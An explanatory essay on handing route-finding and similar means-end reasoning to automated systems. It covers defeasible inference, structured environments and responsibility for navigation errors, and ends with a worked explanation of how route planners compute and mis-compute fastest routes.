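# Delegating means-end reasoning to automated systems in structured environments, and assigning responsibility for their errors

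## What is handed over, and what it means to structure an environment for it

In much everyday planning, a person now sets a goal and an automated system works out the steps to reach it. For example, a driver types in an address and navigation software picks the roads, or a traveller names a city and a date and a booking program assembles the flights. This usually works, in large part because people have paved and signposted the roads, numbered the houses and drawn up the maps, so that fairly simple reasoning about a journey tends to be correct. The subject spans philosophy, engineering and law, since it concerns both why such reasoning succeeds and what should happen when it fails.

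Suppose a driver going home at night through an unfamiliar neighbourhood follows the recommended route to a bridge that collapsed years before. *Vừa dự tiệc sinh nhật 9 tuổi của con gái về*, an article in the Vietnamese outlet Phụ nữ và Gia đình, reports that a man died in much this way in Hickory, North Carolina, in 2022, according to his family's lawsuit against Google. The driver in such a case assumes that a road on the screen can be driven on, and that somebody would have put a barrier across a road that ends in the air. The company behind the map assumes that its record of the bridge is still accurate, or that someone would report the change and the report would reach the right people. The owners of the land may assume that only local people come that way, and the highway authority may assume that the bridge is somebody else's responsibility. These assumptions are reasonable, since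 each holds nearly all the time, and each party relies on the others to do their part.

### Choosing means and choosing goals

The driver handed over means-end reasoning, which is working out what steps will bring about a goal that is already set. In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan describes a person who intends an end, believes that a certain action would help bring it about, and so comes to intend that action as a means to the end. For example, someone who intends to bring about peace and believes that disarmament would help forms the intention to pursue disarmament. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), means include steps that fulfil a precondition, such as registering for a conference in order to attend it, steps that prevent obstacles, and steps that have only some chance of helping.

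A chapter also called *Instrumental Rationality*, in the collection *On Reasoning and Argument*, lists five things that a person reasoning comprehensively about how to reach a goal would have to accept: the means would directly contribute to the goal, the goal is achievable, the means is permissible, no alternative is preferable, and the side effects do not outweigh the benefits. The reasoner repeats this process until reaching a step that someone can carry out, but may cut it short when time or other resources are scarce.

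A driver who asks navigation software for a route delegates some of the tasks on that list more fully than others. The software searches a road network for ways to reach the destination and compares them, usually by travel time. It covers permissibility in part, since its data include restrictions such as one-way streets. It takes almost no account of side effects on the people who live along the route, and a driver who accepts the route seldom considers them either.

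Choosing a means also differs from making a goal more specific. Sylvan borrows a case from the philosopher Henry Richardson in which a diner wants something light and vegetarian, sees that only one salad fits, finds that it would be very nice and orders it. The salad is what "something light and vegetarian" amounts to on that menu, rather than an instrument for getting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "means" more broadly, to include an act that helps to constitute an end, but Sylvan's usage is more helpful for thinking about delegation. A driver who enters a street address has already decided where to go, while one who asks an assistant for "somewhere nice for lunch" lets it decide part of what she wants. If lunch is disappointing, it will be hard to say whether the assistant chose a bad means or the goal was never quite hers.

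A delegated reasoner is an automated system to which someone has handed the choice of means. The term applies whether or not the system deliberates as a person does.

### Inferences that further facts can overturn

The driver's inference from "this road leads home" to "take this road" was reasonable as far as it went. Such an inference is defeasible, meaning that it is sound as things stand but further facts could overturn it. Such a fact, like the missing bridge, is called a defeater. The philosopher Millgram (2025), in *Electronic Conformism and Logical Elitism*, contrasts this with deduction, where true premises guarantee the conclusion whatever anyone learns later.

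His illustration comes from the Covid years. You have a plane ticket, so you conclude that you will be on your way to Zurich next week, which is good enough to act on. But the conclusion fails if your test comes back positive, the authorities reject your entry form, you are in hospital, your alarm does not go off, a strike stops the train to the airport, or you have lost your passport, and the list can always be extended. Besides mishaps, a defeater can be something that matters more than the trip, such as a funeral you have to attend at home. Defeaters of this sort are awkward for a delegated reasoner, because road data could in principle record the state of every bridge but would not include the funeral.

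Millgram thinks that even a careful designer could not write out the whole list for the machine to check. To treat an inference as defeasible is to allow for things one has overlooked, and people are generally unaware of what they are overlooking, so they cannot draw a boundary around what needs checking. He also holds that nobody can explain in a reasonably general way when such inferences go through. He asks readers to take this claim on his word, but the practical difficulty does not depend on it. Asarnow, in *The Reasoning View and Defeasible Practical Reasoning*, also makes defeasibility central, arguing in a separate debate about what reasons for action are that the norms of practical reasoning are characteristically defeasible.

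In a review of Michael Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Millgram writes that someone who runs into a defeater normally keeps the goal, drops that means and looks for another. But people cannot do this all the time. On Bratman's early account, plans spare limited minds from reconsidering everything, so a student who has decided to spend two hours on her exam need not think about the cinema. A driver who accepts a route is also spared this reconsideration, and skips the original deliberation as well.

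A system can go wrong by reasoning badly or by reasoning well from false information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who wants a gin and tonic and reaches for a bottle that she believes contains gin but that contains petrol. Her beliefs and intentions fit together, yet on one familiar view she has no reason to mix that drink. Similarly, a route can be correct according to the map and still end in a river. When people complain that the software "got it wrong", they may mean either kind of error, and the two need different repairs.

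Millgram has in mind procedures that a programmer wrote out step by step. He warns that talk of defeaters for inference rules would be a misstep for trained neural networks, which follow no such written rules. But he expects a similar problem with these networks, since somebody may have to override the output when a case does not resemble the training data.

### Reinforced domains

A plan to get to Zurich can succeed even if its defeaters never run out, partly because other people have dealt with the most likely ones in advance. In this report, a reinforced domain is a field of activity whose physical surroundings, rules and data people have arranged so that simple means-end reasoning in it usually succeeds. The road system is the standard example, and its structure has physical, institutional and informational layers.

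Paving, bridges, signs and barriers make up the physical layer, and some of them prevent errors more reliably than others. Thai PBS World's *GPS leads driver onto motorcycle-only U-turn bridge in Samut Sakhon* describes an 83-year-old woman near Bangkok who was using GPS navigation when she drove her car onto the bridge and got stranded near the top. She did not notice the signs, and a local vendor said that hers was the fourth car to make the mistake. Signs work only if drivers read them, whereas a post in the middle of the ramp would have stopped all four cars.

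The institutional layer consists of traffic rules, standard addresses and the assignment of each stretch of road to a body that must maintain it. Addresses let a person state a goal in a form that a machine can use without guessing. Traffic rules make other drivers predictable, which planning requires. Millgram argues in *A Life Hack with a Future* that other people's means-end reasoning "has to be tightly controlled" if one's own is to produce decent results. He regards this as bad news, because it makes one person's autonomy depend on limits to everybody else's. On the road, these limits seem mild. Drivers give up the choice of which side to drive on, and in return they can plan a journey without wondering which side oncoming drivers will choose.

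Maps, closure notices and live traffic reports form the informational layer, which can fail while the other layers work. In 2026 Google Maps showed part of the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed when it was open, and sent drivers down a narrow country road between Dunkeld and Pitlochry. The Serbian outlet Kurir, in *Haos zbog jedne greške na Google Maps-u*, reported that motorhomes, cars with trailers and a large bus met coming from opposite directions with little room to pass, so a drive of about ten minutes sometimes took 45. Residents were almost blocked in. Transport Scotland, the national transport agency, told drivers that the main road was open. Google blamed a technical problem and removed the false closure, though deCourville (2026), in *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland*, described days of major traffic problems. Drivers had little reason to doubt the closure. As Kurir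 points out, most people who see a closure on the screen will assume there has been an accident or roadworks, and closure notices would be useless if they didn't.

A reinforced domain also has boundaries that software may fail to mark. A delivery driver heading for Foulness Island, on the English coast, followed GPS directions onto the Broomway, a tidal path of roughly six miles that people should cross only on foot and with a guide. The driver had to abandon the van as the water rose, according to Mint's *Wrong turn?*. On a map, the Broomway is a line joining two places, like any road, but it lacks the arrangements that normally let a driver infer from such a line that the route is drivable, and the tide floods it every day.

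Calling an environment "reinforced" means only that simple reasoning usually works there for a certain kind of traveller (the ramp in Samut Sakhon may suit motorcycles very well). It does not imply that arranging the environment was worth it. Sometimes the arrangement makes things worse for people who do not fit it. Millgram tells of a friend visiting the United States who needed a Covid test to fly home. The online form demanded a home address in one of the fifty states, whereas on a paper form the friend could have left the field blank or crossed something out. Designers can amend the form for cases that recur. But every amendment takes coding, debugging and training, and creates openings for new exceptions, so managers attend to the kinds that turn up often. The other kinds, each too rare to be worth fixing, may together account for most of the trouble. Millgram offers no figures for this,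 but a fallen bridge, a motorcycle ramp, a false closure and a tide have little in common, and providing for one would not provide for the others.

### Advising, acting under supervision, acting alone

In *Second-Order Decisions*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2023) treats delegation as one of several strategies for avoiding case-by-case decisions, alongside firm rules, routines and coin tosses. He advises keeping down the combined burden of making decisions and making mistakes, although he warns that no simple metric covers both. He says delegation requires little thought from the delegator beforehand but may require a lot from someone else when the decision arises. This describes delegating to a trusted colleague better than delegating to software. A computer produces a route in moments, but people did the heavy thinking earlier, when they surveyed the roads, wrote the program and decided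 what it would ignore.

Sunstein also notes that a delegator can keep various kinds of control or give it up entirely. With automated systems, it helps to distinguish three degrees of delegation. In the first, the system only advises, as when navigation software gives directions to someone driving an ordinary car. Meaningness' *instructed activity*, a chapter of an online book, uses this as an example of taking instructions into account while doing something. When told to turn left, the driver still has to work out which left turn is meant and when to make it, and check that it doesn't lead into a river. In the second, the system acts while a person supervises, as when a car steers and brakes by itself but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In the third, the system acts alone, as with a driverless taxi or a program that buys a plane ticket without asking.

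The degree of delegation affects who can catch a defeater. Advice has no effect until the driver turns the wheel, so the driver can check it first. Under supervision, the car carries on unless the driver intervenes in time. When the system acts alone, it will act despite a defeater that neither its sensors nor its data register, unless something outside the system stops it. A driver can also move from one degree towards another without changing a setting. Kurir remarks that most drivers no longer check why the navigation sends them a particular way. A driver who follows every instruction unexamined is in effect letting the system decide.

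### Cause, blame, accountability and liability

In 2026 a car carrying five Chinese citizens fell into an excavation in Malaysia, on an unopened stretch of road where workers were building a culvert. All five went to hospital. Police said the driver had been using a navigation app and had turned onto the stretch by mistake (Gazeta.Ru, 2026, *Водитель доверился навигатору и упал с пассажирами в карьер*). The question of who was responsible involves several separate questions.

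One question is what caused the harm. The wrong turn and the hole both did, and the app may have too, though the police account does not make clear whether its route crossed the closed stretch or the driver had strayed from the route. Something can cause harm without anyone having done wrong, and digging a hole is a normal part of building a culvert. Blame is a separate question, which depends on whether someone deserves criticism for what they did or failed to do. The Malaysian police opened an investigation into careless driving, which raises the question of whether the driver was to blame but does not answer it. They also reminded motorists that temporary closures may not reach the maps in time. That is a reason for drivers to take care, but it is also a known weakness that map companies and road builders might have done something about.

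Accountability is the duty to explain an event to someone entitled to ask about it. The company behind the app might have to explain what its map showed that night, and the builders how they had fenced the site, even if neither had done anything wrong. Liability is the duty to pay for the harm. It can fall on a party that nobody blames, such as an insurer.

Delegation can change who bears responsibility, sometimes by design. Sunstein observes that people hand over decisions partly to avoid responsibility for them. He cites Jean Bodin, the sixteenth-century French jurist, who defended an independent judiciary because it let a monarch point to the judges when a necessary decision was unpopular. Those judges could answer for their decisions, but a route planner cannot pay damages or deserve reproach, so any responsibility the driver gives up must fall on some other person or company, or on nobody.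 The remaining questions are when it is safe to hand the choice of means to an automated system, and who should answer for the error when a defeater gets through.

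## Judging whether an environment is structured enough to delegate

A simple rule for crossing a river is that anyone with a rowboat can row across. The computer scientist McCarthy (1980) pointed out in *Circumscription* that this rule needs qualifying. The boat must have oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other. Someone who keeps adding conditions will end up with a rule almost impossible to apply, and other people will still think of conditions it lacks. This is the qualification problem. McCarthy encountered it when he tried to design a program that would choose its actions by logical deduction, because no workable set of sentences seemed to state everything that even a simple action requires.

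His answer was a formal rule for jumping to conclusions, which he called circumscription. The reasoner supposes that nothing stands in the way of using the boat except what the known facts imply. If they imply no leak or missing oar, the reasoner concludes that the boat will do. To put this in symbols, let A be a sentence that states the facts and let P be a property, such as preventing the use of the boat. Circumscribing P means accepting every statement of the form

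(A(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x))) → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x))

where A(Φ) is the sentence A with some property Φ in place of P. In words, if the facts would still hold with Φ in place of P, and everything with Φ also has P, then nothing has P without having Φ. The effect is to give P to as few things as the facts allow. For example, if the facts list three objects as blocks, circumscription yields the conclusion that there are no other blocks, and anyone who then adds a fourth to the list must withdraw it.

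McCarthy illustrates this with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. A solver suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out. When told the intended answer, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. Convention rules out such things in a puzzle, but someone at a real river should treat the claim that nothing prevents the crossing as a hypothesis, and may want to look for more facts before acting on it.

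Navigation software makes a similar inference when it treats a road as open because its data show no closure. The inference is safe to the extent that any obstacle would have appeared in the data. Much of the work of structuring an environment makes obstacles rarer or more likely to appear in the data.

An operator can estimate the chance that a journey fails by counting how often past journeys failed for any reason, foreseen or not. If a thousand deliveries along a road produce two failures, the estimate covers obstacles nobody listed, as long as the road and the traffic stay much the same. McCarthy objects to replacing the jump with a probability because people settle on the normal picture of a situation, with no bridge and no sea monster, before they consider such possibilities at all, let alone how likely each one is. That is a fair objection to giving every possible obstacle its own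 probability, but it doesn't rule out counting failures overall. Structure also helps with this method, since past results are a better guide in an environment that someone keeps stable.

### What structure takes out of the task

In the early 1990s, AI researchers began to study how an agent could create this stability for itself. Hammond and Converse (1991), in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, noted that research on learning usually had agents exploit regularities they found in the world. An agent that deals with the same surroundings for a long time can also create and maintain regularities. Hammond (1990), in *Learning and Enforcement*, had already classified such efforts and outlined their trade-offs. Hammond, Converse and Grass (1995), in *The Stabilization of Environments*, used "stabilization" for a kind of routine upkeep, such as restocking the pantry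 and putting things back where they belong. Someone who always returns the hammer to the same hook never has to plan a search for it. Stabilizing therefore reduces the variety of situations a reasoner has to deal with, though some of the tidying turns out to be unnecessary.

Kirsh (1996), in *Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself*, represents a task as a network of states joined by actions, where some states are goals. Doing the task means finding a path to a goal, and an animal can do better without becoming cleverer by changing the network. One way is to refuse bad starting points, which Kirsh calls "Just Say No". A beaver that judges a stream to be beyond its building skills looks for another, and a predator may put off hunting until the rain stops. Filtering out hard cases improves both the average result and the worst one. Kirsh separates such changes from those that leave every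 option in place but reduce the mental work of choosing. For example, numbering motorway exits adds no new route but saves the driver from working out which turning is which.

Refusing hard cases requires some way of recognising them. Kirsh notes that there are often cues, but the delivery driver acted on none at the tidal path to Foulness Island. Kirsh also warns that a change that helps with one task may do harm overall. Chimpanzees leave good nutcracking stones in commonly used places, which saves searching for them, but the stones might also attract predators. Similarly, reserving a road for cars makes it easy to route cars along it, but makes the road useless to pedestrians.

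In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill (1997) look at why people can usually make one decision without thinking about the others. They use "lifeworld" to mean an environment described by the customary ways of acting in it. Shoppers do not need to remember where each grocery store keeps its butter, because every store has a dairy section, usually along a wall and recognisable from a distance. Hospital staff cannot see whether an instrument is sterile, so they rely on conventions. They treat a tongue depressor as clean if it is wrapped in paper and dirty if it is in the bin, and cleaners disinfect surfaces whether or not anything has contaminated them. Other arrangements make problems noticeable, such as the smell that suppliers add to natural gas.

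Agre and Horswill also give a formal condition for splitting up a task. They model an environment as a set of states and a set of actions, each of which turns one state into another. If an agent can leave one part of a task alone while working on the other, it can combine a method for each part into a method for the whole. For example, two lamps with separate switches can be lit one at a time. But if an electrician rewires them so that the only possible action flips both at once, and one lamp is on while the other is off, no number of flips will light both, even though either lamp would be easy to light on its own.

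Their program Toast, a simulated short-order cook, needs very little reasoning in a predictable kitchen. It picks a material that is already cooking, looks up the next step and cleans any dirty tool that the step requires. It stores no plan, because the state of the kitchen shows what remains to be done. This works partly because an egg always goes from unbroken to broken to beaten to cooked, and because one clean spoon is as good as another. This structure removes the need to consider how decisions affect each other. Drivers' decisions did affect each other when the false closure on the A9 sent them down a country road. The detour would have suited any one of them, but they all took it and blocked each other's way.

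A designer may not know which properties of the environment a specialised agent depends on, as Horswill writes in *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment*. For example, a route planner could depend for years on a county clerk who reports every bridge closure, and nobody would find out until the clerk retired.

### Environments built around machines

The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that robots and AI systems succeed when people build an environment to suit their limited abilities. He calls this enveloping, a term that Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, traces to robotics, where a robot's envelope is the space it can reach. Floridi's example is the dishwasher. A humanoid robot at the sink would have to recognise dishes and handle each one properly, and Robbins imagines it scouring a nonstick pan or washing a tablet computer that it mistook for a plate. A dishwasher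 does not need this judgement because it is a closed box, but the envelope works partly because the person who loads it keeps out the pan and the tablet.

Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* opens a discussion of Floridi's 2023 book *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. In that discussion, the philosopher Massimo Durante examines Floridi's claim that enveloping turns difficult tasks into complex ones. The machine may have far more to do, but the work is less difficult. Floridi also compares chess with football. The rules of chess fix every possible move, whereas people could kick a ball before there were rules, and the rules of football only limit what players may do. He expects AI to do best where people can turn an activity into something like chess. Road traffic is closer to football, since a driver can physically turn into a closed road. An online form with a drop-down menu is closer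 to chess, because users can only choose answers on the list.

Floridi thinks that digital technologies exert "relentless pressure" to make natural environments artificial, and that the open question is how people manage the change. In *Enveloping the World*, Floridi (2013) called for designs that limit the harm to people. Robbins gives an example of such harm: if governments spend a growing share of their road budgets on infrastructure for driverless cars, people who cannot afford such a car will have to put up with crumbling roads.

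Floridi describes when machines succeed, and Robbins turns this into a condition for when people may use them. He thinks people should know a machine's inputs, outputs, function, boundaries and training data before using it. He prefers this to requiring that its decisions be explainable, since some useful systems work in ways nobody can put into words. For example, a program that classifies moles takes a picture and returns "malignant" or "not malignant". A doctor can judge whether to use it without understanding how it decides, but she needs to know whether the training pictures came mostly from fair-skinned patients.

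Robbins says that if nobody can foresee a system's inputs, its outputs must be such that this doesn't matter. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, could receive any input and would still only produce a legal move. A driverless car also meets endless new situations, but its outputs can kill. Robbins advises assessing a driverless car as its users experience it, with all its sensors and algorithms together. Ordinary navigation software only draws lines and gives instructions, but if it is assessed the same way, the whole system includes a driver who turns when told to, so the output that matters is a car on a particular road.

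The same point applies to one of Robbins's favourable examples, an algorithm that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. He reasons that if the algorithm misses a case, the caller is no worse off than without it. This is true only if the person taking the call listens as carefully as before.

Parts of the argument are dated. Robbins thought in 2019 that it would be wrong to use machines whose envelope is too hard to build, such as driverless cars. But an operator can build an envelope for part of the road network and keep the vehicle inside it, as formal limits on where a vehicle may drive itself are meant to do. He also accepted that his rule would exclude general-purpose AI, which he considered too fanciful to discuss. Assistants that accept almost any request are now common, so the rule would exclude a good deal of existing software unless someone narrowed what it can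 do, for example with interfaces built for AI agents. The core of the proposal is still useful, mainly because it tells people what to look for. Robbins grants that an enveloped machine may still be terrible at its job, but people who know what the job is can count how often the machine succeeds.

### How well people reason without the machine

Whether delegating makes sense depends on how well people would do otherwise, and Millgram (2023) has a low opinion of that. In *Practical Nihilism*, he makes the best case he can for the view that people are so bad at working out what to do that they hardly know what doing it well would look like. Much of his evidence comes from medicine. For centuries doctors were confident in treatments that did not work. They improved when they began to count results, perhaps because deaths are easy to count. Even recently, surgeons commonly injected cement into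 fractured bones without reliable evidence that it helped. After two careful studies found it no better than a placebo, some surgeons at a conference insisted that they had seen it relieve pain in patient after patient. In most other areas of life nobody counts results, and Millgram thinks it would be silly to feel more confident there merely because counting is harder.

He adds that people are also terrible at noticing defeaters. Fund managers usually have causal arguments that seem to make sense, yet he has heard that being right about 60 per cent of the time is very good. He suspects that they overlook the defeaters of those arguments. A checklist with the most common defeaters at the top would not be enough, because a defeater that nobody has yet encountered could be devastating.

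This is good evidence that confidence is a poor guide where nobody checks results, but weaker evidence about daily life in general. Patients often recover by themselves, so a useless treatment can appear to work, and fund managers compete against other people who are trying to outguess them. Finding the way home is different, because a driver who gets it wrong doesn't arrive. Without trying to, she keeps a rough count of how often she is right. But she never sees how long the other road would have taken, and may believe for years that a slower route is a shortcut. Millgram makes an exception for simple bodily actions such as lifting a cup, which he thinks evolution has debugged. Finding one's way on a well-kept road network may be another exception, thanks to road builders and sign makers.

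Millgram's summaries of *A Life Hack with a Future* help explain why such places exist. In one chapter he argues that one person's planning depends on limits to everybody else's, because people can keep track of what might defeat their plans only where others choose normal means to their ends. A driver joining a motorway could not allow for every odd thing that other drivers might do, such as stopping in the slow lane for a picnic. In another chapter he suggests that practices and technologies tend to drop out of use when people find it hard to anticipate what might go wrong with them. This seems plausible for products that people can abandon, but it is less reassuring about an official form that they have to complete.

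### When a procedure becomes code

Millgram's most direct argument about automation concerns official forms. A program carries out only the steps someone has specified, so it can't allow for an exception the programmer didn't think of. An inference that ought to be open to correction is therefore carried out as if it were a deduction. This harms the people whose circumstances should have counted as an exception.

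The friend who needed a Covid test in the United States ran into this again on her way home. The compulsory entry form had two options for where she had been vaccinated, in the country she was entering or elsewhere, and the right answer was both. It also carried a warning of criminal penalties for false information. On a paper form, she could have ticked both boxes and written a note in the margin.

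Paper forms also went to people, often local, who could decide what to do about the note. Millgram recalls the bank branch manager to whom a customer could explain an unusual situation. A call centre worker today is probably looking at the same form as the customer and has no more power to change it. That power now belongs to the people who write the procedure and those who instruct them. There are few of them, since copying software costs almost nothing and a small team can write the code for an entire bank.

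He compares this with the Soviet bloc, where getting an exception took *protektsia*, or connections to somebody who could intervene. He expects most people without such connections to avoid ever needing an exception, which he calls electronic conformism. Drawing on the philosopher John Stuart Mill, he argues that their lives will fit them badly and that they will spend more and more of the day on autopilot. Innovation may suffer too, because people who start something new usually need others to bend a few rules. A few people with technical skills can game the system, for instance by writing an app that keeps trying for a vaccination appointment, but such an app does not help someone the rules class as ineligible.

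Millgram gives examples but no measurements, so it is hard to know how common such cases are. His comparison also shows that discretion can lead to favoritism, as it did with *protektsia*, which benefited people with the right friends. A rigid form applies equally to everyone, but people whose cases don't fit it need someone who can make an exception, whether or not they have connections.

Millgram argues that refining the rules as exceptions turn up takes work each time and creates new exceptions. This clearly applies to the vaccination form. To allow for vaccinations in two countries, officials would have to decide which certificates to accept from a long list of countries. If they accepted blood tests instead, they would need a list of approved laboratories and threshold levels. Someone vaccinated in two countries may well also have unusual documents.

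Millgram suspects that the rare cases managers leave alone make up most of the trouble. Whether they do depends on how sharply frequency falls from one kind of exception to the next. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, and the second most common turns up half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Rules for the hundred most common kinds would then cover only about 53 per cent of cases. But if the second kind were a quarter as common as the first, the third a ninth, and so on, the same hundred rules would cover over 99 per cent. Millgram's answer holds in the first situation but largely fails in the second. An organisation could find out which situation it was in by recording the cases it turned away.

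Trained systems have no written rules to refine, so Millgram expects people who want good results from them to try to match their general sensibility. He recalls Wittgenstein's pupil, who learns to count in twos but after 1000 continues with 1004 and 1008, convinced that he is going on in the same way. A trained system may diverge from people like this when a case is unlike its training data. Its owners will have invested too much to give it up, and they cannot correct it by rewriting a line of code. People may then find that they are the ones who count as odd. A trained system that accepts ordinary sentences does have an advantage over a menu, because it can take in the answer "both", though it may not do anything sensible with it.

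The argument about forms does not depend on the claim that people are almost entirely incompetent at managing exceptions, and is hard to reconcile with it. Millgram regrets the loss of the branch manager, but if the manager could not tell a good exception from a bad one, the bank lost little by replacing him with a form. The complaint makes sense only if some people with local knowledge can recognise some defeaters. The argument about normal behaviour requires only that people have limited attention, and the case for counting requires only that unchecked confidence is unreliable. Millgram himself says he is not claiming that people can do nothing effectively. Someone deciding whether to delegate can set aside the sweeping claim and compare how often the software gets this particular task wrong with how often she would.

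### Five questions to ask before delegating

These arguments suggest five questions about any task that someone is thinking of handing to a machine:

1. Does anyone count the successes and failures?
2. Are the defeaters few, and would somebody detect them in time?
3. Does someone maintain the structure?
4. Can a person whom the procedure does not fit get an exception?
5. How bad is an error that nobody detects?

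The last question determines how good the other answers have to be. Patchy records and occasional maintenance may be enough if an undetected error means arriving ten minutes late, but even a good record may not be enough if an error could kill someone. After n similar and independent trips without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. So 3,000 trouble-free trips only rule out rates above roughly one in a thousand. That would be reassuring about delays but not about collapsed bridges, for which people also need inspections and barriers.

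A driver who wants software to choose her motorway route to another city can reasonably let it do so, provided that she still watches the road and obeys the signs. A navigation company can compare predicted with actual arrival times for many vehicles, and she will know herself if she doesn't arrive. The usual defeaters are closures, crashes and queues, and so many drivers run into them that reports tend to arrive quickly. A highway authority maintains the road. If the route doesn't suit her, she can leave at the next exit and the software will work out another. A mistaken route will usually waste time and fuel. The judgement may change for the driver of a tall lorry if the software has no record of its height, since every low bridge on the way to the motorway is then a possible defeater. It also changes if she wants the car to steer itself, because she might have only seconds to catch an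 error.

Now suppose she is driving to a mountain hut and the software proposes an unpaved track. Few people drive it, and those who turn back may never report it. If thirty drivers got through last summer without trouble, the failure rate could still be nearly 10 per cent, and their trips are weak evidence of the track's condition after a winter of snow. A storm may have washed out a bend, or the owner may have locked a gate, and she may discover this only where the track is too narrow to turn the car round. There may be no one responsible for the track's upkeep, and the map does not show whether there is. She can ignore the route, but that is little help once she is stuck, especially without a phone signal. An error that would be a nuisance on the motorway could leave her outside overnight in freezing weather.

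So she should treat the track as a suggestion and ask someone who has driven it recently, such as the keeper of the hut. She could also stop before a doubtful stretch and walk it first, since Kirsh includes scouting ahead among the ways of changing a task. But she can still delegate most of the journey. The software will probably show the motorway and the track as one line with a single arrival time, so she has to decide for herself where to stop relying on it. She should decide before she leaves the paved road, while she can still make a phone call and turn the car round.

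## Checking what a route planner takes for granted, and how it fails

The planner calculates the route on the screen, and its single arrival time, from a simplified model of the roads. It stores the road network as a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links. Most nodes are junctions, and each link is a stretch of road that runs in one direction from one node to another, so a two-way street needs two links and a one-way street only one. Every link has a weight, usually the number of minutes it takes to drive. It may also have attributes, such as a surface type or a height limit, which can change the weight or rule out the link for some vehicles. The planner looks for the route whose links have the lowest total weight.

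### How the planner finds the fastest route

Comparing every possible route would take too long, because the number of routes grows rapidly with the size of the network. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published a much faster method in 1959. It keeps a provisional travel time for each node and makes these times final one by one, starting with the node nearest the starting point.

Suppose a driver at A wants to get home to D. She can reach B, beside a river, in 4 minutes, and cross a bridge from B to D in another 6. Or she can drive to C in 9 minutes and take the main road from C to D in 5. Dijkstra's algorithm works through this small network as follows:

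1. It starts at A with a time of 0, and gives B a provisional time of 4 and C a provisional time of 9.
2. B has the lowest provisional time, so its 4 minutes become final. Continuing over the bridge gives D a provisional time of 4 + 6 = 10.
3. C comes next, and its 9 minutes become final. The main road would reach D in 9 + 5 = 14, which is worse than 10, so D keeps its time of 10.
4. Only D is left, so its 10 minutes become final. Tracing the steps back gives the route A, B, D.

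The time for B is final this early because any other route to B would first pass through another node, and all the others are further from A than B is. The same reasoning applies at each step as long as no link has a negative travel time. This guarantees that no route in the graph is faster than the one found.

If a flood destroys the bridge and nobody updates the graph, the link from B to D is still listed as 6 minutes, so the algorithm goes through the same steps and gives the driver the same route. The algorithm has worked correctly, because it finds the fastest route in the graph and has no information about the river itself. If someone deletes the link, it returns the main road, which takes 14 minutes. If nobody does, the driver may fail to see the gap and drive into the river. If she does see it and turns round, she spends 4 minutes getting to B, 4 going back and 14 on the main road,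 a total of 22 minutes, which is 8 more than she needed.

Dijkstra's method alone is still slow on a continental network with millions of junctions, so many planners do part of the work in advance, for example by building a contraction hierarchy. The software ranks the nodes by importance and removes them one at a time, from least to most important. Where removing a node would break a fastest route, the software adds a shortcut link with the same total cost. In the example, removing B would leave a shortcut from A to D that costs 10 minutes. When a request comes in, the software searches from both ends of the journey and only moves towards more important nodes, so it skips most minor streets. *Customizable Contraction Hierarchies* (Bläsius, Buchhold and colleagues, 2025) reviews a version that prepares the layout of the network separately from the costs, and finds that it performs competitively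 with the main alternatives. When traffic changes, the operator has to recalculate the costs of the shortcuts but can keep the rest.

The shortcut from A to D depends on the bridge, even though it no longer lists the bridge. An operator who records a closure must also update every shortcut that crosses the closed link, or the planner will keep returning the 10-minute route. Modern methods make these updates fast, so it usually takes longer to find out that the bridge is gone.

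Travel times on each link also vary with the time of day. To give an arrival time for a rush-hour journey, the planner has to predict how long each link will take when the driver reaches it. It can do this by combining past speeds at that hour with the speeds that phones and cars are reporting now. Dijkstra's method still works with these varying times, provided that a driver who enters a link later never reaches the end of it sooner.

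These predictions assume that traffic will behave much as it did before, so they can be badly wrong about a road that has closed without anyone recording it. Nobody is driving on the road, so no speeds come in, and if the software fills the gap with the usual speed, the road will look open but quiet. A designer could treat a sudden absence of cars on a busy road as a sign of a closure, but this wouldn't help on a lane where hours normally pass between cars.

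### Why choosing the fastest route favours some errors

A route planner can make errors in its data more harmful because it picks the route that looks fastest. Suppose ten routes between two towns all take 20 minutes, but an error in the data makes one look like it takes 18. If drivers picked at random, one in ten would take that route, but the planner recommends it to all of them. An error that made a route look like it takes 22 minutes would have no effect, because the planner would never choose that route.

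This happens even when the estimates are right on average. Suppose the errors in the ten estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one minute. The lowest estimate will then be about 18.5 minutes on average, although the journey still takes 20. With a hundred routes, it will be about 17.5. So the planner will tend to underestimate the journey time of the route it picks, and the error grows with the number of options.

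A road missing from the map does less damage than a mapped road that cannot be driven. If the map lacked an 18-minute road, drivers would take a 20-minute one and lose two minutes. But a mapped road that cannot be driven may attract many drivers, because it often appears to cut straight across an obstacle that other routes go around. The tidal path to Foulness Island looks like such a shortcut, and so does a collapsed bridge. A map company that is unsure about a track therefore has a reason to leave it out, although that is hard on the people who live along it.

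Errors in estimated speed often correct themselves. Once drivers take the route that looked like 18 minutes, their phones show that it takes 20. A false closure is harder to correct, because the planner diverts the drivers whose journeys would have shown that the road was open. It can also cause far more delay than a missing road does, because drivers crowd onto the same detour, as they did beside the A9.

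The same thing happened in Germany on 29 May 2025, Ascension Day and the start of a four-day weekend, when Google Maps wrongly showed major roads in several parts of the country as closed. According to TechSpot's *German roads thrown into chaos after Google Maps mislabels highways as closed* (2025), a huge number of drivers looked for alternatives and caused long jams on smaller roads. People called the police and local authorities to ask what was happening. Engadget's *Google Maps falsely told drivers in Germany that roads across the country* (2025) reported that the problem lasted only a few hours and that its cause was unclear.

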